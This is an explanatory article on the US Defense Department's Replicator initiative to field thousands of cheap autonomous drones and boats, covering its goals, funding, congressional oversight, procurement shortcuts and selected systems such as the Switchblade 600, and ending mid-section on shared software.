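# The Replicator initiative and its software for commanding thousands of low-cost drones

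## What Replicator set out to do

Replicator was a United States Department of Defense initiative to supply American forces with thousands of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and other vehicles by August 2025. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, coordinated the work. The planners had China in mind as the adversary. By the summer of 2025 the department had fielded only hundreds of the vehicles, according to a former defence official cited in *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers.

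In September 2024 the department added a second effort, Replicator 2, for defences against small drones, and the original effort became Replicator 1. Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, under an executive order, so either name may appear in later documents and officials' titles.

### The two speeches

Hicks first spoke about Replicator at the National Defense Industrial Association's conference on emerging technologies in Washington, to an audience mostly from the defence industry. Breaking Defense (2023) reported her saying that the country still benefited from weapons that are "large, exquisite, expensive, and few", and that Replicator would speed up a slow shift toward ones that are "small, smart, cheap, and many". She named no products but said that details would follow within weeks, though the Pentagon would be "cagey" about what it shared, particularly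 with China.

Hicks returned to the subject on 6 September at the Defense News Conference in Arlington, Virginia. In *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter, explain that the draft of the August speech had grown too long, so they moved much of the Replicator material into a follow-up. They regard the two speeches as one announcement. Their history is useful on how the small group around Hicks made its decisions, but it is also a defence of their own work, and the Pentagon reviewed it before publication.

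According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), Hicks asked listeners in her September speech to imagine solar-powered pods of sensors afloat at sea, ground vehicles that carry supplies and scout ahead of troops, satellites launched scores at a time, and "flocks" of aircraft at many altitudes. She had not yet selected any systems, but she was more definite about the method. Replicator would speed up work the armed services already had under way, rather than become a new "program of record" (a formal acquisition program with its own budget line). The name reflected her aim of replicating the process of getting a weapon from prototype to mass production, as well as the weapons themselves.

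### What exactly she promised

The commitment was to field attritable autonomous systems (roughly, self-directing machines cheap enough to risk losing) "at a scale of multiple thousands", in "multiple domains", within 18 to 24 months. Counted from the August speech, that put the deadline between the end of February 2025 and the end of August 2025. A year into the effort, the Department of Defense quoted Hicks giving the deadline as "by end of August 2025".

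The wording left a lot of room for interpretation. "Multiple thousands" must mean at least two thousand, but Hicks gave no figure in either speech. Two domains would satisfy "multiple". In a November session with reporters, transcribed by the Defense Writers Group (2023), she said the department was looking at every domain without forcing a program into each. "Field" is the strictest word in the promise. When Hicks took questions after the August speech, she talked about getting the systems "in the hands of warfighters", which requires more than signing a contract or finishing a vehicle at the factory. In November she told reporters that her test of success was whether the department fielded thousands of these systems in the time allowed.

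That test does not require the drones to work together, so three thousand drones would pass it even if each had its own operator and no link to the others.

The goal of "multiple thousands in multiple domains" came out of a feasibility check. In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, recommended that the department's leaders concentrate on one large bet with a near-term result, which the group called "The Thing" until they had a name. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who had long argued for large numbers of cheap precise weapons, then helped judge whether programs already in the budget, or in the request for 2024, could supply enough hardware within two years. Hicks and Sherman write that this analysis did much to shape the goal. They add that the goal had to meet operational needs and that the command responsible for the Pacific had asked for such systems, but they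 don't calculate how many drones a war with China would take. The public record is therefore better evidence of what officials thought industry could build than of what commanders needed.

### The military reasoning

Hicks's case began with China's advantage in mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." At the same conference Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, called China's expansion the largest military buildup since the Second World War, according to MilitarySpot's *Innovation Strategy to Counter China’s Military Buildup* (2023), a reprint of a Pentagon news story. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) gives countering that mass as the focus of Replicator's first round. Hicks proposed a different sort of mass, made of machines that would be harder to plan for and harder to hit, rather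 than matching China ship for ship. She said these machines could help "a determined defender stop a larger aggressor", and Taiwan is the obvious case.

The war in Ukraine was the precedent for Replicator. The War Zone's *Replicator Is DoD’s Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports that in the August speech Hicks pointed to Starlink satellite internet, commercial satellite pictures and the Switchblade, a small American attack drone. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 low-cost systems a month to offset Russia's larger forces. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address* (2024), Hicks said in London late that year that cheap autonomous machines, used alongside traditional forces, had increased the scale and accuracy of both surveillance and attack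 in the war.

The lesson may not carry over well to the Pacific. Ukraine's drones fly from positions on land near the front. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the systems chosen for Replicator have the range for the Indo-Pacific and can operate in its weather.

The argument also favors dispersal, because a force that puts its sensors and missiles on a few expensive ships loses much of its strength with each ship. If it spreads the same functions over many small craft, an enemy has to find and destroy far more targets for the same effect, and the loss of any one craft is minor and need not kill anyone.

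Price enters through the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what a defender spends to stop a weapon with what the attacker spent on it:

cost-exchange ratio = (interceptors fired per drone × price of one interceptor) ÷ price of one drone

Hicks told reporters in November 2023 that the drones would cost "tens of hundreds of thousands of dollars per unit", according to the transcript (presumably a slip for "tens or hundreds"), and contrasted them with machines that cost millions. The Congressional Research Service explains the logic without giving prices, so this example assumes a $100,000 drone and, purely for illustration, a $1 million missile to stop it. If the defender fires one missile per drone, it spends 10 times as much as the attacker. A thousand drones cost the attacker $100 million, and stopping them all costs the defender $1 billion. If the defender fires two missiles at each drone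 to be safe, the ratio doubles to 20. But if the defender can bring down each drone with $20,000 worth of gunfire, the ratio falls to 0.2, and the attacker spends more than the defender.

So the drone has to be both cheap and dangerous enough that the enemy must shoot at it. The enemy can ignore a drone that cannot reach or damage its target, which is why the worry about range matters.

Some critics doubted that large numbers were the right goal. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee that "chasing mass" was an inferior way to gain an advantage over China's forces. He wanted uncrewed systems built into the main force to solve particular operational problems, and he expected industry to struggle to produce thousands of militarily useful machines quickly. Hicks and Sherman reply that nobody thought cheap mass was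 sufficient to win, and Pentagon officials consistently described Replicator as a supplement to ships and crewed aircraft. This answers the charge that Replicator neglected other forces, but not Clark's objection to the goal, because counting vehicles does not measure whether they solve operational problems.

### What the terms mean

"Attritable" comes from attrition. The Pentagon applies it to uncrewed platforms affordable enough for commanders to accept a higher risk of losing them. The definition sets no price ceiling, and at the first senior meeting on Replicator one of the armed services wanted a clear definition that would not conflict with its other modernisation priorities. "Attritable" is weaker than "expendable", since a commander may well hope to get an attritable aircraft back, though Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, treats the two words as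 equivalent. According to The War Zone, the Air Force had begun saying "affordable mass" instead because "attritable" suggested too much willingness to lose the machines. Klare also thought Replicator might speed up the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, a large drone meant to fly beside crewed jets. Hicks ruled that out a month later, saying those aircraft were not meant to be attritable and were not part of the initiative.

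A loitering munition, such as the Switchblade, is a small armed aircraft that circles while its operator or software looks for a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Replicator's label covers these weapons, which are designed to be lost, as well as scout drones that should usually return.

"Autonomous" is the loosest of these words. In the Replicator speeches, it means that a machine can do some of its work without a person steering it, even if that work is only holding a course to a point on a map. A boat that navigates by itself but leaves every decision to fire to a sailor is autonomous in this sense, though it is not an autonomous weapon.

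The Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

Hicks did not say which side of that line Replicator's weapons would fall on. She said that the department would develop them in keeping with its "responsible and ethical approach" to AI. The War Zone took this as a hint that people would still decide when to use lethal force, which is only a guess, though a reasonable one. As late as March 2024, Public Citizen (2024), an American advocacy group, published a joint letter asking Hicks and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to clarify that the initiative would not involve autonomous weapons.

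### Many drones or a swarm

A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another to carry out a mission. Collaborative autonomy is the software that lets them coordinate, dividing tasks among the vehicles without a person directing each one. Many drones flying at once, even in formation, are not a swarm unless they coordinate in this way.

Coordination can let the same number of drones reach more targets despite the same losses. Suppose a commander sends 100 attack drones against 50 targets, assigning two to each target before launch, and the defender shoots down half the drones at random. For about twelve targets, both drones are shot down and no attack arrives. At another twelve or so, both drones get through and the second may be wasted. If the 50 surviving drones can work out which targets no longer have an attacker and reassign themselves, every target still gets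 one.

For the reassignment to work, each drone must know which others survive and where they are, and the drones must share a list of targets and agree on the new plan before they run out of fuel. They exchange most of this information by radio, which an enemy will try to jam. If the drones can't reassign themselves, the commander has to give each one new orders through an operator, so a larger fleet needs more operators and radio links.

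At the November 2023 session, a reporter told Hicks that a builder of autonomous boats had said 500 vessels could fall into formation by themselves "tomorrow", but that the complex behaviour everyone was hoping for was a long way off. Hicks did not dispute this, but answered that the problem was largely software, that the vehicle is mostly "a bus" for the technology aboard, and that software improves faster than traditional military hardware. The second round of systems, which she approved in the summer of 2024, emphasised communications, command software and other requirements for collaborative autonomy. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that swarming would probably need further advances in artificial intelligence, networking or both.

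The arguments for Replicator depend on coordination to different degrees. Those based on dispersal and the cost-exchange ratio hold, at least in part, for drones that never exchange a message, but the boldest claims require a swarm. When Replicator launched, The War Zone wrote that war games had shown autonomous systems to be decisive in a fight over the Taiwan Strait. It was describing "massive swarms", so those results are little evidence of how thousands of separately controlled drones would perform.

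### What is public and what is secret

The department published the goal, the deadline, an approximate total cost and the names of some of the products and companies. It withheld the full list of systems, the quantities and the plans for using them. Hicks told reporters that the purpose was to "create dilemmas for China". She and Sherman say the department was open about its intent as a deterrent, but kept quiet about details that Chinese intelligence could exploit. They say the team decided early on that some details would never be released. A formal guide to what was classified followed in the spring of 2024.

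Mike Gallagher, the chairman of a House Armed Services Committee subcommittee, complained at an October 2023 hearing that lawmakers, industry and the public still lacked details about Replicator nearly two months after its announcement. The department later briefed members behind closed doors, and Gallagher's view of the program improved. But in January 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed whether Congress was getting enough information as a key issue.

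The secrecy makes Replicator hard to assess from open sources. If a type of drone is missing from the public list, the department may never have bought it, or may have bought many and classified the purchase. When Hicks said in August 2024 that Replicator was "on track", there was no published count of deliveries to check her claim against.

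## How systems were chosen, funded and overseen

Officials have said far more about how they chose Replicator's drones than about which ones they chose. The fullest account comes from Hicks and Sherman, who were defending their own work. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025) provides a check on that account, based on 29 interviews the three carried out in Congress, the Pentagon, industry and universities as graduate students at Harvard. The check is only partial because one of them had spent a summer working at DIU and they wrote their recommendations for DIU.

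### Two committees

Hicks ran Replicator through the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which she co-chaired with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The group met every three months, and its members included the civilian heads of the services and the commanders of American forces around the world. Most of the same organisations also met monthly as the Defense Innovation Working Group, under Doug Beck, the director of DIU. DIU prepared the steering group's papers and followed up on problems between meetings, a role Hicks called the "engine room".

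The steering group had existed at a lower level since 2021. Hicks raised it to her own level with a five-page charter dated 28 August 2023, the day she announced Replicator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s newly elevated Innovation Steering Group preps for first Replicator event* (2023), whose reporter obtained a copy of the charter, says the group would work on one "operational gap" at a time and aim to close it in under 18 months. A gap qualified only if it was a problem for the joint force, the department was not solving it fast enough, forces needed a solution before the five-year budget plan ended, and commercial technology offered a way to speed up the work.

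The charter mentioned neither Replicator nor drones. Hicks and Sherman say that they left out only these two things, and that the department's leaders had in effect agreed to the concept by agreeing to the charter. That is overstated, since most of the leaders did not know what the new arrangements would be used for. An early nickname for the idea was "Trojan Horse". Hicks showed the speech in advance to a small group that included Austin and Grady, and her staff sent the final text to the service secretaries' offices only the evening before she gave it. She wanted to launch before anyone could weaken the idea.

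The secrecy worked, but it also caused problems. Haley and colleagues found that the announcement confused people across the department and that the services were late to start training operators and arranging maintenance. They recommend consulting the services earlier in future efforts. Hicks consulted them earlier for Replicator 2.

### From a stated need to a contract

The steps in the Pentagon's normal process are done in sequence. A combatant command, a headquarters that directs American forces in a region or for a particular function, reports a need. The Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior officers, examines the need and approves a formal "requirement". The department then budgets to meet it, Congress provides the money, and companies compete for the contract. Bill Greenwalt, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gave typical times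 for these steps in testimony to the House in October 2023. By his figures, seven or eight years can pass before a company has a contract (Greenwalt, 2023, *DOD’s Replicator Program*).

Replicator had the same steps, but Hicks fixed the goal and the deadline first and then had her officials look for needs and products to fit:

1. Indo-Pacific Command stated the need. It had already told Hicks and Grady how it might use cheap autonomous systems, and had put them at the top of a list of things it wanted DIU to speed up.
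2. The services nominated systems, largely from work they already had under way. Other commands joined in at the steering group's first meeting, on 28 September 2023, with lists of systems they had tried out in pilot projects.
3. The command, the Joint Staff and the service concerned confirmed that each system met a validated requirement.
4. Hicks, working with Grady through the steering group, approved a nomination or sent it back for more work.

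The third step best shows how they saved time. Ordinarily the three organisations confirm in turn, as a memo passes from office to office for weeks. Hicks said in August 2024 that for Replicator the officials settled it together on a secure call, "at the highest level if needed".

Other people worked on the later steps at the same time. Some estimated how many drones each manufacturer could build and at what price, and looked for existing contracts the department could use to order more. Others added up the cost and looked for funding. Hicks approved the first tranche shortly before Christmas 2023, about 12 weeks after the first meeting. Hicks and Sherman say this part of the process normally takes one to two years.

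Haley and colleagues report that Hicks began without a formal requirement and that DIU later asked the Joint Staff to find existing ones that matched, mainly because it needed them to get funding approved. This shortcut is common, and they see little risk in it for products already on the market. But it is a weaker test than the normal one, because a broadly worded requirement, such as one for more reconnaissance, would fit many drones, including some without the range for the Pacific. There was also little independent check, because the steering group had nearly the same members as the council that validates joint requirements.

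The services could buy systems by adding to contracts they already had. If no existing contract was suitable, DIU could advertise a problem and give companies about ten days to reply with five pages or fifteen slides. It then heard pitches from the best and negotiated an agreement exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The exemption saves time but leaves more to the skill of the government's negotiators, for instance in settling who owns the software. Haley and colleagues write that the Pentagon is short of people who can negotiate these agreements well.

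| Step | Normal time, from Greenwalt | Replicator's first tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a requirement | 2 to 3 years | About 12 weeks, including the choice of systems |
| Obtain the money | 3 years | About 7 months from announcement to appropriation |
| Choose a company and sign a contract | Almost 2 years | Not public; DIU usually needs 2 to 3 months, but averaged over 6 in fiscal 2023 |
| Build a production line | 18 to 24 months | Existing lines where possible; first deliveries in May 2024 |

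The comparison slightly favors Replicator because Greenwalt's times are for a weapon that starts from nothing, whereas DIU looked for products that were on sale or nearly so, and the services had already spent years on some of them. By August 2024, the department had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, with more than 50 major subcontracts, according to *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024).

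### Why it was neither an office nor a program

Replicator had a deadline and a committee but barely existed as a separate item in the budget. The military services owned the programs and signed most of the contracts, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) coordinated them. Congress did much to shape this arrangement.

When Hicks settled on the idea, the department had already sent Congress its budget request for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. Anything new would have to start between budgets. Congress guards against such "new starts", programs it has not yet agreed to fund, because they commit public money before lawmakers have considered them. On 27 July 2023, a month before the announcement, the Senate Appropriations Committee published a report rejecting "blanket authority" for new starts outside the normal cycle. The senators wrote that the department had not fully used its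 existing powers to move money. They also thought decisions had generally become faster and sounder since the services took over authority for buying weapons.

Hicks and Sherman treated the senators' report as a list of conditions. They would use only existing budget lines, or move money with the consent of Congress, and they would leave the services in charge of buying. They say they wanted this anyway because of the experience of Robert Gates, a former defense secretary who set up a central task force to get more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan. Appropriators kept pressing him to dissolve it, and he changed its name and structure several times to placate them. The task force succeeded, but Hicks and Sherman think it left little lasting change in the offices that buy weapons. It is impossible to know whether they would have chosen the same design without the senators' report,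 but the report came first and the design closely matches it.

As exceptions to the rule, DIU awarded software contracts itself and paid for the initial solicitations for almost all the new systems in the second tranche. It could do this because House appropriators, who were much keener on DIU than the senators were, had given it unusually flexible money. Its accounts received $983 million for fiscal 2024, and it could choose whether to spend part of that on research, purchases or maintenance.

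Because the services remained in charge, they also paid. Haley and colleagues found that resistance was strongest once the services learned that much of the money would come from their other programs. DIU reduced this resistance by choosing systems the services already wanted, such as the Switchblade 600, which the Army was already using. This was politically sensible, but it makes Replicator's effect harder to measure, since the Army might have bought more Switchblades without it. For the second tranche, Hicks required whoever nominated a system to find the money for it, except for the shared software, and by her account the nominators did not seem to mind.

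### Where the money came from

Before the launch, Hicks's team estimated that the first year would cost about $500 million. They expected to take this from existing budget lines or money they could move, and to request another $500 million for fiscal 2025. Hicks announced the two-year total of about $1 billion in March 2024. In November 2023 she had given reporters only a proportion, which she and Sherman quote as "about 0.5 percent" of the defence budget. Half a percent of a budget of more than $800 billion would be over $4 billion, so either she misspoke or the quoted figure has a misplaced decimal point.

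The plan depended on Congress passing the 2024 budget roughly on time, but it passed almost six months late, in March 2024. In February, still without a new budget, the department asked to reprogram $300 million in fiscal 2023 money from accounts that were underspending. Reprogramming means moving money from the purpose for which Congress provided it to another. For equipment purchases, the department needed approval from the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees for any transfer above $15 million or 20 percent of the budget line, whichever was less.

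Sources differ on how Congress provided Replicator's first-year money. The Congressional Research Service lists the $300 million request and a further $200 million in the 2024 appropriations, which together equal the first-year estimate of $500 million. Haley and colleagues also describe a budget of about $500 million that combined appropriated and reprogrammed money, and they write that the reprogramming was approved. Hicks and Sherman say instead that the Senate appropriators did not wait for the four committees, but cancelled the money in its old accounts and put it into the 2024 act for Replicator.

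If they are right, some or all of the $200 million was the same money that the department had asked to move, and adding the two figures counts it twice. But they also say that the department and Congress agreed to put a figure in the act, "more than $200,000,000", that was lower than the real total. The first year may therefore have come to $500 million. Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, gave a figure consistent with that total in April 2025, when he wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million so far.

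The second $500 million was harder to secure. In August 2024 Albon reported that the Pentagon had secured nearly $1 billion for fiscal 2024 and 2025, but Congress never passed a regular defence budget for 2025. Instead it kept the department on a continuing resolution, which largely freezes each budget line at the previous year's amount. Hicks and Sherman point to $500 million for attritable autonomous systems in the large budget law that the president signed on 4 July 2025, which they read as a replacement for the missing money. The signing came eight weeks before the August deadline, so the money could pay for drones already on order, but hardly for a new production line that would deliver in time.

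None of these sums is the full cost. They may leave out what the services spent on their own second-tranche nominations, and they don't appear to cover operating and maintaining the drones, which the services pay for. Haley and colleagues doubted that DIU could repeat the reprogramming on a larger scale and proposed a standing budget of at least $500 million a year.

### Whether the timetable could work

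Greenwalt thought Replicator was worth attempting, but he objected that the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines" except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal rules. To meet the deadline, the department would have to compress up to eight years of decisions into a few months.

He doubted that reprogramming would be quick enough and suggested using Rapid Acquisition Authority, which allows the department to redirect up to $800 million and tell Congress afterwards. He predicted that some services would nominate pet projects that were years from production, and that others would hide programs that were ready, for fear of losing the money to someone else's program. He also warned that companies would not invest in factories while the department kept its choices secret.

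Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another witness at the same hearing, was more encouraging. He argued in CNAS's *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023) that the armed forces needed Replicator to escape a long decline into fewer and costlier weapons. This is a reason to try Replicator, but it doesn't answer Greenwalt's point about time.

The officials replied that they had found the time by running the steps in parallel, within existing law. The record supports them on the choice of systems. They made it in twelve weeks, well within Greenwalt's "few months", although they did so partly by bypassing the normal requirements process, as he had said they must. He was more accurate about money. Hicks chose the kind of transfer that needed the committees' consent, partly to build trust with them, and Congress did not provide the funds until March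 2024. She and Sherman say that Replicator was meant to manage without special funding, but that "it did assume a regular process".

The funding delay mattered because, on Greenwalt's figures, a company needs 18 to 24 months to build a production line once it has the money. A line begun in March 2024 would then be ready between September 2025 and March 2026, after the deadline. On those figures, only products with a line already running, or companies willing to invest before they had a contract, could help meet the promise. The department had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025, which is consistent with this account but doesn't prove that late funding was the cause.

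His prediction about the services is harder to check. Hicks sent some nominations back for further development, so not everything the services offered was ready. Nobody has said publicly that a service held back a good program.

### What Congress was told

Mike Gallagher, who complained in October 2023 about the lack of detail, had invited Hicks to testify at a House Armed Services Committee hearing the month before, saying, "I want Replicator to work. I want to understand it better." He then held a hearing on Replicator and took evidence from outside analysts. He also warned the department not to pay for drones by cutting long-range anti-ship missiles, and Hicks assured him that it would not.

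The officials' main defence was that they had informed Congress in private. DIU's deputy director, Aditi Kumar, represented it at several dozen briefings for members, committees and staff, and in February 2024 the department sent Congress a classified spending plan for the first tranche. Haley and colleagues heard almost the opposite complaint from the Pentagon's side, that the appropriators asked for so many detailed updates that answering them took up far more of DIU's time than it had expected. Both complaints can be true, because the staff who controlled the money were probably better able to insist on answers than an ordinary member, and the public got very little information.

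Hicks and Sherman justify the silence mainly by security, since naming the budget lines would have shown China what kinds of drones to expect. But their account also gives reasons unrelated to security. In the autumn of 2023 they had not yet chosen any systems or settled where the money would come from. They also kept quiet about one possible source, a $1 billion fund for DIU proposed by House appropriators, because they feared that linking it to Replicator would turn the Senate against it. They now concede that giving a total and a funding strategy sooner might have prevented some of the criticism. Within the department, DIU had wanted to announce more systems than Hicks did.

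Congress had stronger oversight tools than briefings. It could require regular reports by law or ask its auditors, the Government Accountability Office, to examine Replicator, as the Congressional Research Service noted in January 2026. In July 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general had announced an investigation into, among other things, whether the chosen systems would meet the needs of forces in the Pacific. The Research Service described the investigation as still under way in January 2026.

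Day-to-day oversight inside the Pentagon depended heavily on Hicks, who read weekly progress reports from DIU. *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reports that senior officials said the program was on schedule largely because of her. She left office on 20 January 2025, seven months before the program's deadline. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, abolished both committees and put a single chief technology officer in charge of innovation. In his memorandum, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026), he complained that "councils proliferate while accountability diffuses".

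## The drones and boats that were bought

Hicks approved two rounds of purchases for Replicator 1 through the two committees that Hegseth later abolished, and the department made part of each round public. For the first round, tranche 1.1, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024) named only one product, the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the Californian company AeroVironment. The tranche also included small uncrewed boats, which DIU would pick through a competition, and equipment for stopping enemy drones. The department kept some of the counter-drone equipment and some other maritime systems classified.

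Six months later, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024) named more products for tranche 1.2. The Army would get two small scout aircraft, the Ghost-X from the defence company Anduril and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. The Marine Corps would get Anduril's Altius-600, another loitering munition. The tranche also included the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft for which Anduril and three other companies were building rival prototypes. Apart from the shared software, the rest of the tranche was classified, and the department described the classified systems only as cheap long-range strike weapons and uncrewed maritime systems.

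In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed Anduril's Dive-LD, an uncrewed submarine, as only "reportedly" selected, based on an August 2024 news story.

The Pentagon did not announce ranges or prices, so the figures below come from manufacturers, the boat competition and an Army budget request. A dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Type | Range or endurance | Price | Buyer | Selection |
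|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (1.1) | Loitering munition | 40 to 60 km; 40 minutes | Below $231,000; perhaps $170,000 | Army | Official |
| Small boats (1.1) | Uncrewed surface craft | 500 to 1,000 nautical miles (sought) | – | Navy | Type official, makers only reported |
| Ghost-X (1.2) | Scout aircraft | – | – | Army | Official |
| C-100 (1.2) | Scout aircraft | Up to 74 minutes | – | Army | Official |
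| Altius-600 (1.2) | Loitering munition | – | – | Marine Corps | Official |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle (1.2) | Uncrewed aircraft, in prototype | – | – | Air Force | Official |
| Dive-LD | Uncrewed submarine | – | – | – | Reported |

According to DefenseScoop's *Army’s fiscal 2026 budget proposal aims to equip infantry brigades*, the Army asked for about $68 million to buy 294 Switchblade munitions, 98 control units and other items under LASSO, its program for portable loitering munitions. Each munition must cost less than about $231,000, which would be the price if the munitions took all the money. A weaker source, the drone blog article *U.S. Army’s $170,000 Switchblade Drone Battles $500 FPVs* from Bolt Flight, gives a price of $170,000. That figure is plausible, since 294 munitions at that price would cost $50 million and leave $18 million for everything else.

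Both figures fit Hicks's "tens or hundreds of thousands" of dollars, but they are far above the $500 that a small attack drone can cost in the war in Ukraine. Bolt Flight puts the Javelin, an anti-tank missile, at $221,000 a round, and according to The War Zone the Switchblade 600 carries the same warhead. The Army is therefore paying roughly the price of a Javelin for a weapon that can also wait in the air before it strikes. At $170,000, the cost-exchange ratio of 10 in the earlier example falls to about 6.

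### One Switchblade attack, from launch to impact

Suppose a soldier wants to destroy a tank 40 km away. The soldier plans the flight on a touch-screen tablet before launch, and can set up the launch tube and fire alone in under ten minutes. The munition opens its wings and cruises at 113 km/h, so it reaches the area in about 21 minutes. It can fly for at least 40 minutes, which leaves about 19 minutes to find the tank.

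The promised endurance of 40 minutes limits how useful the advertised ranges are in practice. An older AeroVironment datasheet gives a range of more than 40 km, and one that AeroVironment (2025) issued in April 2025 gives more than 60 km, or more than 90 km if the operator hands control to someone else on the way. At 60 km the munition has about 8 minutes left to search. Reaching 90 km would take 48 minutes at cruising speed, so the munition would have to fly longer than the promised 40.

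Once there, the munition circles. According to AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600*, its cameras can detect and track moving or stationary targets while it sends live video to the operator. The operator has to judge whether the vehicle on the screen is a tank, and whether it is the right one, and selects it by tapping the image.

The operator commits to the attack by arming the warhead. Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* describes this as a required human-in-the-loop sequence meant to confirm the target. The munition then steers itself toward the target at up to 185 km/h.

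The operator can "wave off" the attack until the last few seconds, after which nobody can stop it. Waving off sends the munition back to circling, and the operator can commit again if the battery allows. At top speed the munition covers about 51 metres a second, so a wave-off two seconds before impact happens when it is roughly 100 metres from the target.

An operator can use the wave-off after noticing non-combatants too close to the target, according to Seapower. Army officials also wrote, in budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, that soldiers could attack targets they would previously have ruled out because other weapons risked too much collateral damage. So although the wave-off may spare bystanders in a particular attack, it may also lead soldiers to attempt more attacks near bystanders.

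To call off an attack after committing to it, the operator also needs a working radio link. AeroVironment encrypts the link and makes it hop between frequencies so that it is harder to jam, but an enemy could still cut it.

In this sequence a person picks the target, which makes the Switchblade 600 a semi-autonomous weapon under the definition in Directive 3000.09. A newer version, Block 2, can detect and classify vehicles, aircraft and ships by itself, according to AeroVironment (2025), so the operator sees a label as well as a picture. The operator still taps a target on a tablet and can still wave off the attack. The company's datasheet for Block 2 dates from late September 2025, after Replicator's deadline, and in February 2026 the company announced a $186 million Army order for Block 2 and a smaller model (AeroVironment, 2026). The munitions that the Army received by August 2025 were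 therefore probably the earlier version.

### What the other machines do by themselves

The Altius-600 is the same class of weapon, and the Marine Corps commandant, General Eric Smith, said it was for precision strikes beyond the operator's line of sight. The department said the Marines would get it for "fielding and expanded experimentation", so some of the munitions counted toward Replicator's total were partly for learning how to use them.

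Infantry companies would use the Ghost-X and C-100 to scout and find targets. A soldier tells the aircraft where to go and watches the video, while the aircraft flies itself. Soldiers can change the payload quickly, so the same aircraft can do different jobs. The Washington Times (2024), citing the manufacturer's website, reports that the C-100 can fly for up to 74 minutes with a payload. It also reports that Anduril announced in September that the Army had chosen the Ghost-X, two months before Hicks announced the drone as part of Replicator.

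The Enterprise Test Vehicle was much less finished. General Jim Slife, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, recommended it as a modular aircraft on which program offices could try out new components and ways of using weapons. In November 2024 the department announced plans to spend "the next year" developing and demonstrating designs with the four companies, then put some of them into large-scale production. That year would end three months after Replicator's deadline of August 2025. In the same announcement, the department still promised to field the selected systems by the deadline, which for this aircraft could have meant a few early examples at best.

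DIU asked for much more autonomy in the boats. More than a hundred companies applied to its competition, called Production-Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary (PRIME). According to the text quoted in Naval News' *US Navy Sets Sights on Fielding Autonomous Swarming Drones*, DIU wanted a boat that could cross hundreds of miles of contested water by itself, wait in an assigned area while watching for threats, then sprint to "interdict" a vessel trying to escape. The boat would steer between set points and avoid obstacles, but a person would at least have to assign the area. "Interdict" could mean anything from shadowing a ship to ramming it, and the term leaves open who would decide to use force.

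sUAS News (2024) reprinted the performance that DIU wanted: 500 to 1,000 nautical miles in moderate seas with 1,000 pounds of payload, several days of waiting with enough fuel kept for the return, and a sprint of at least 35 knots. These are targets for bidders, so they don't establish what any boat achieved.

The Department of Defense has not said which boats it bought for Replicator, but it says the Navy chose a prototype under a DIU solicitation in July 2024. The most likely candidate is Saronic's Corsair, a 24-foot boat. The Defense Post's *US Navy Taps Saronic to Rapidly Produce Corsair Autonomous Surface Vessels* reports that Saronic designed it for Replicator. According to gCaptain, the Corsair can carry about 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles and has a top speed above 35 knots, which closely matches the specifications DIU listed. The Navy later gave Saronic a $392 million production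 contract.

The Department of Defense also bought a second boat, the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), from the company BlackSea, but its connection to Replicator is less clear. According to the U.S. Navy's *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025), the Navy awarded a production contract for it in July 2024. That page describes the boats as craft for experiments and fleet support and does not link them to Replicator.

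The Dive-LD, if the department did buy it, is the machine that most needs to run without an operator. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submarine has to navigate and do its work alone until it surfaces or comes near a receiver.

### Why they needed shared software

Most of these were existing products, but Beck said some were newer systems, according to Defense Daily's *Replicator Picks Include Both Deployed Capabilities, Newer Systems, DIU Director Says*.

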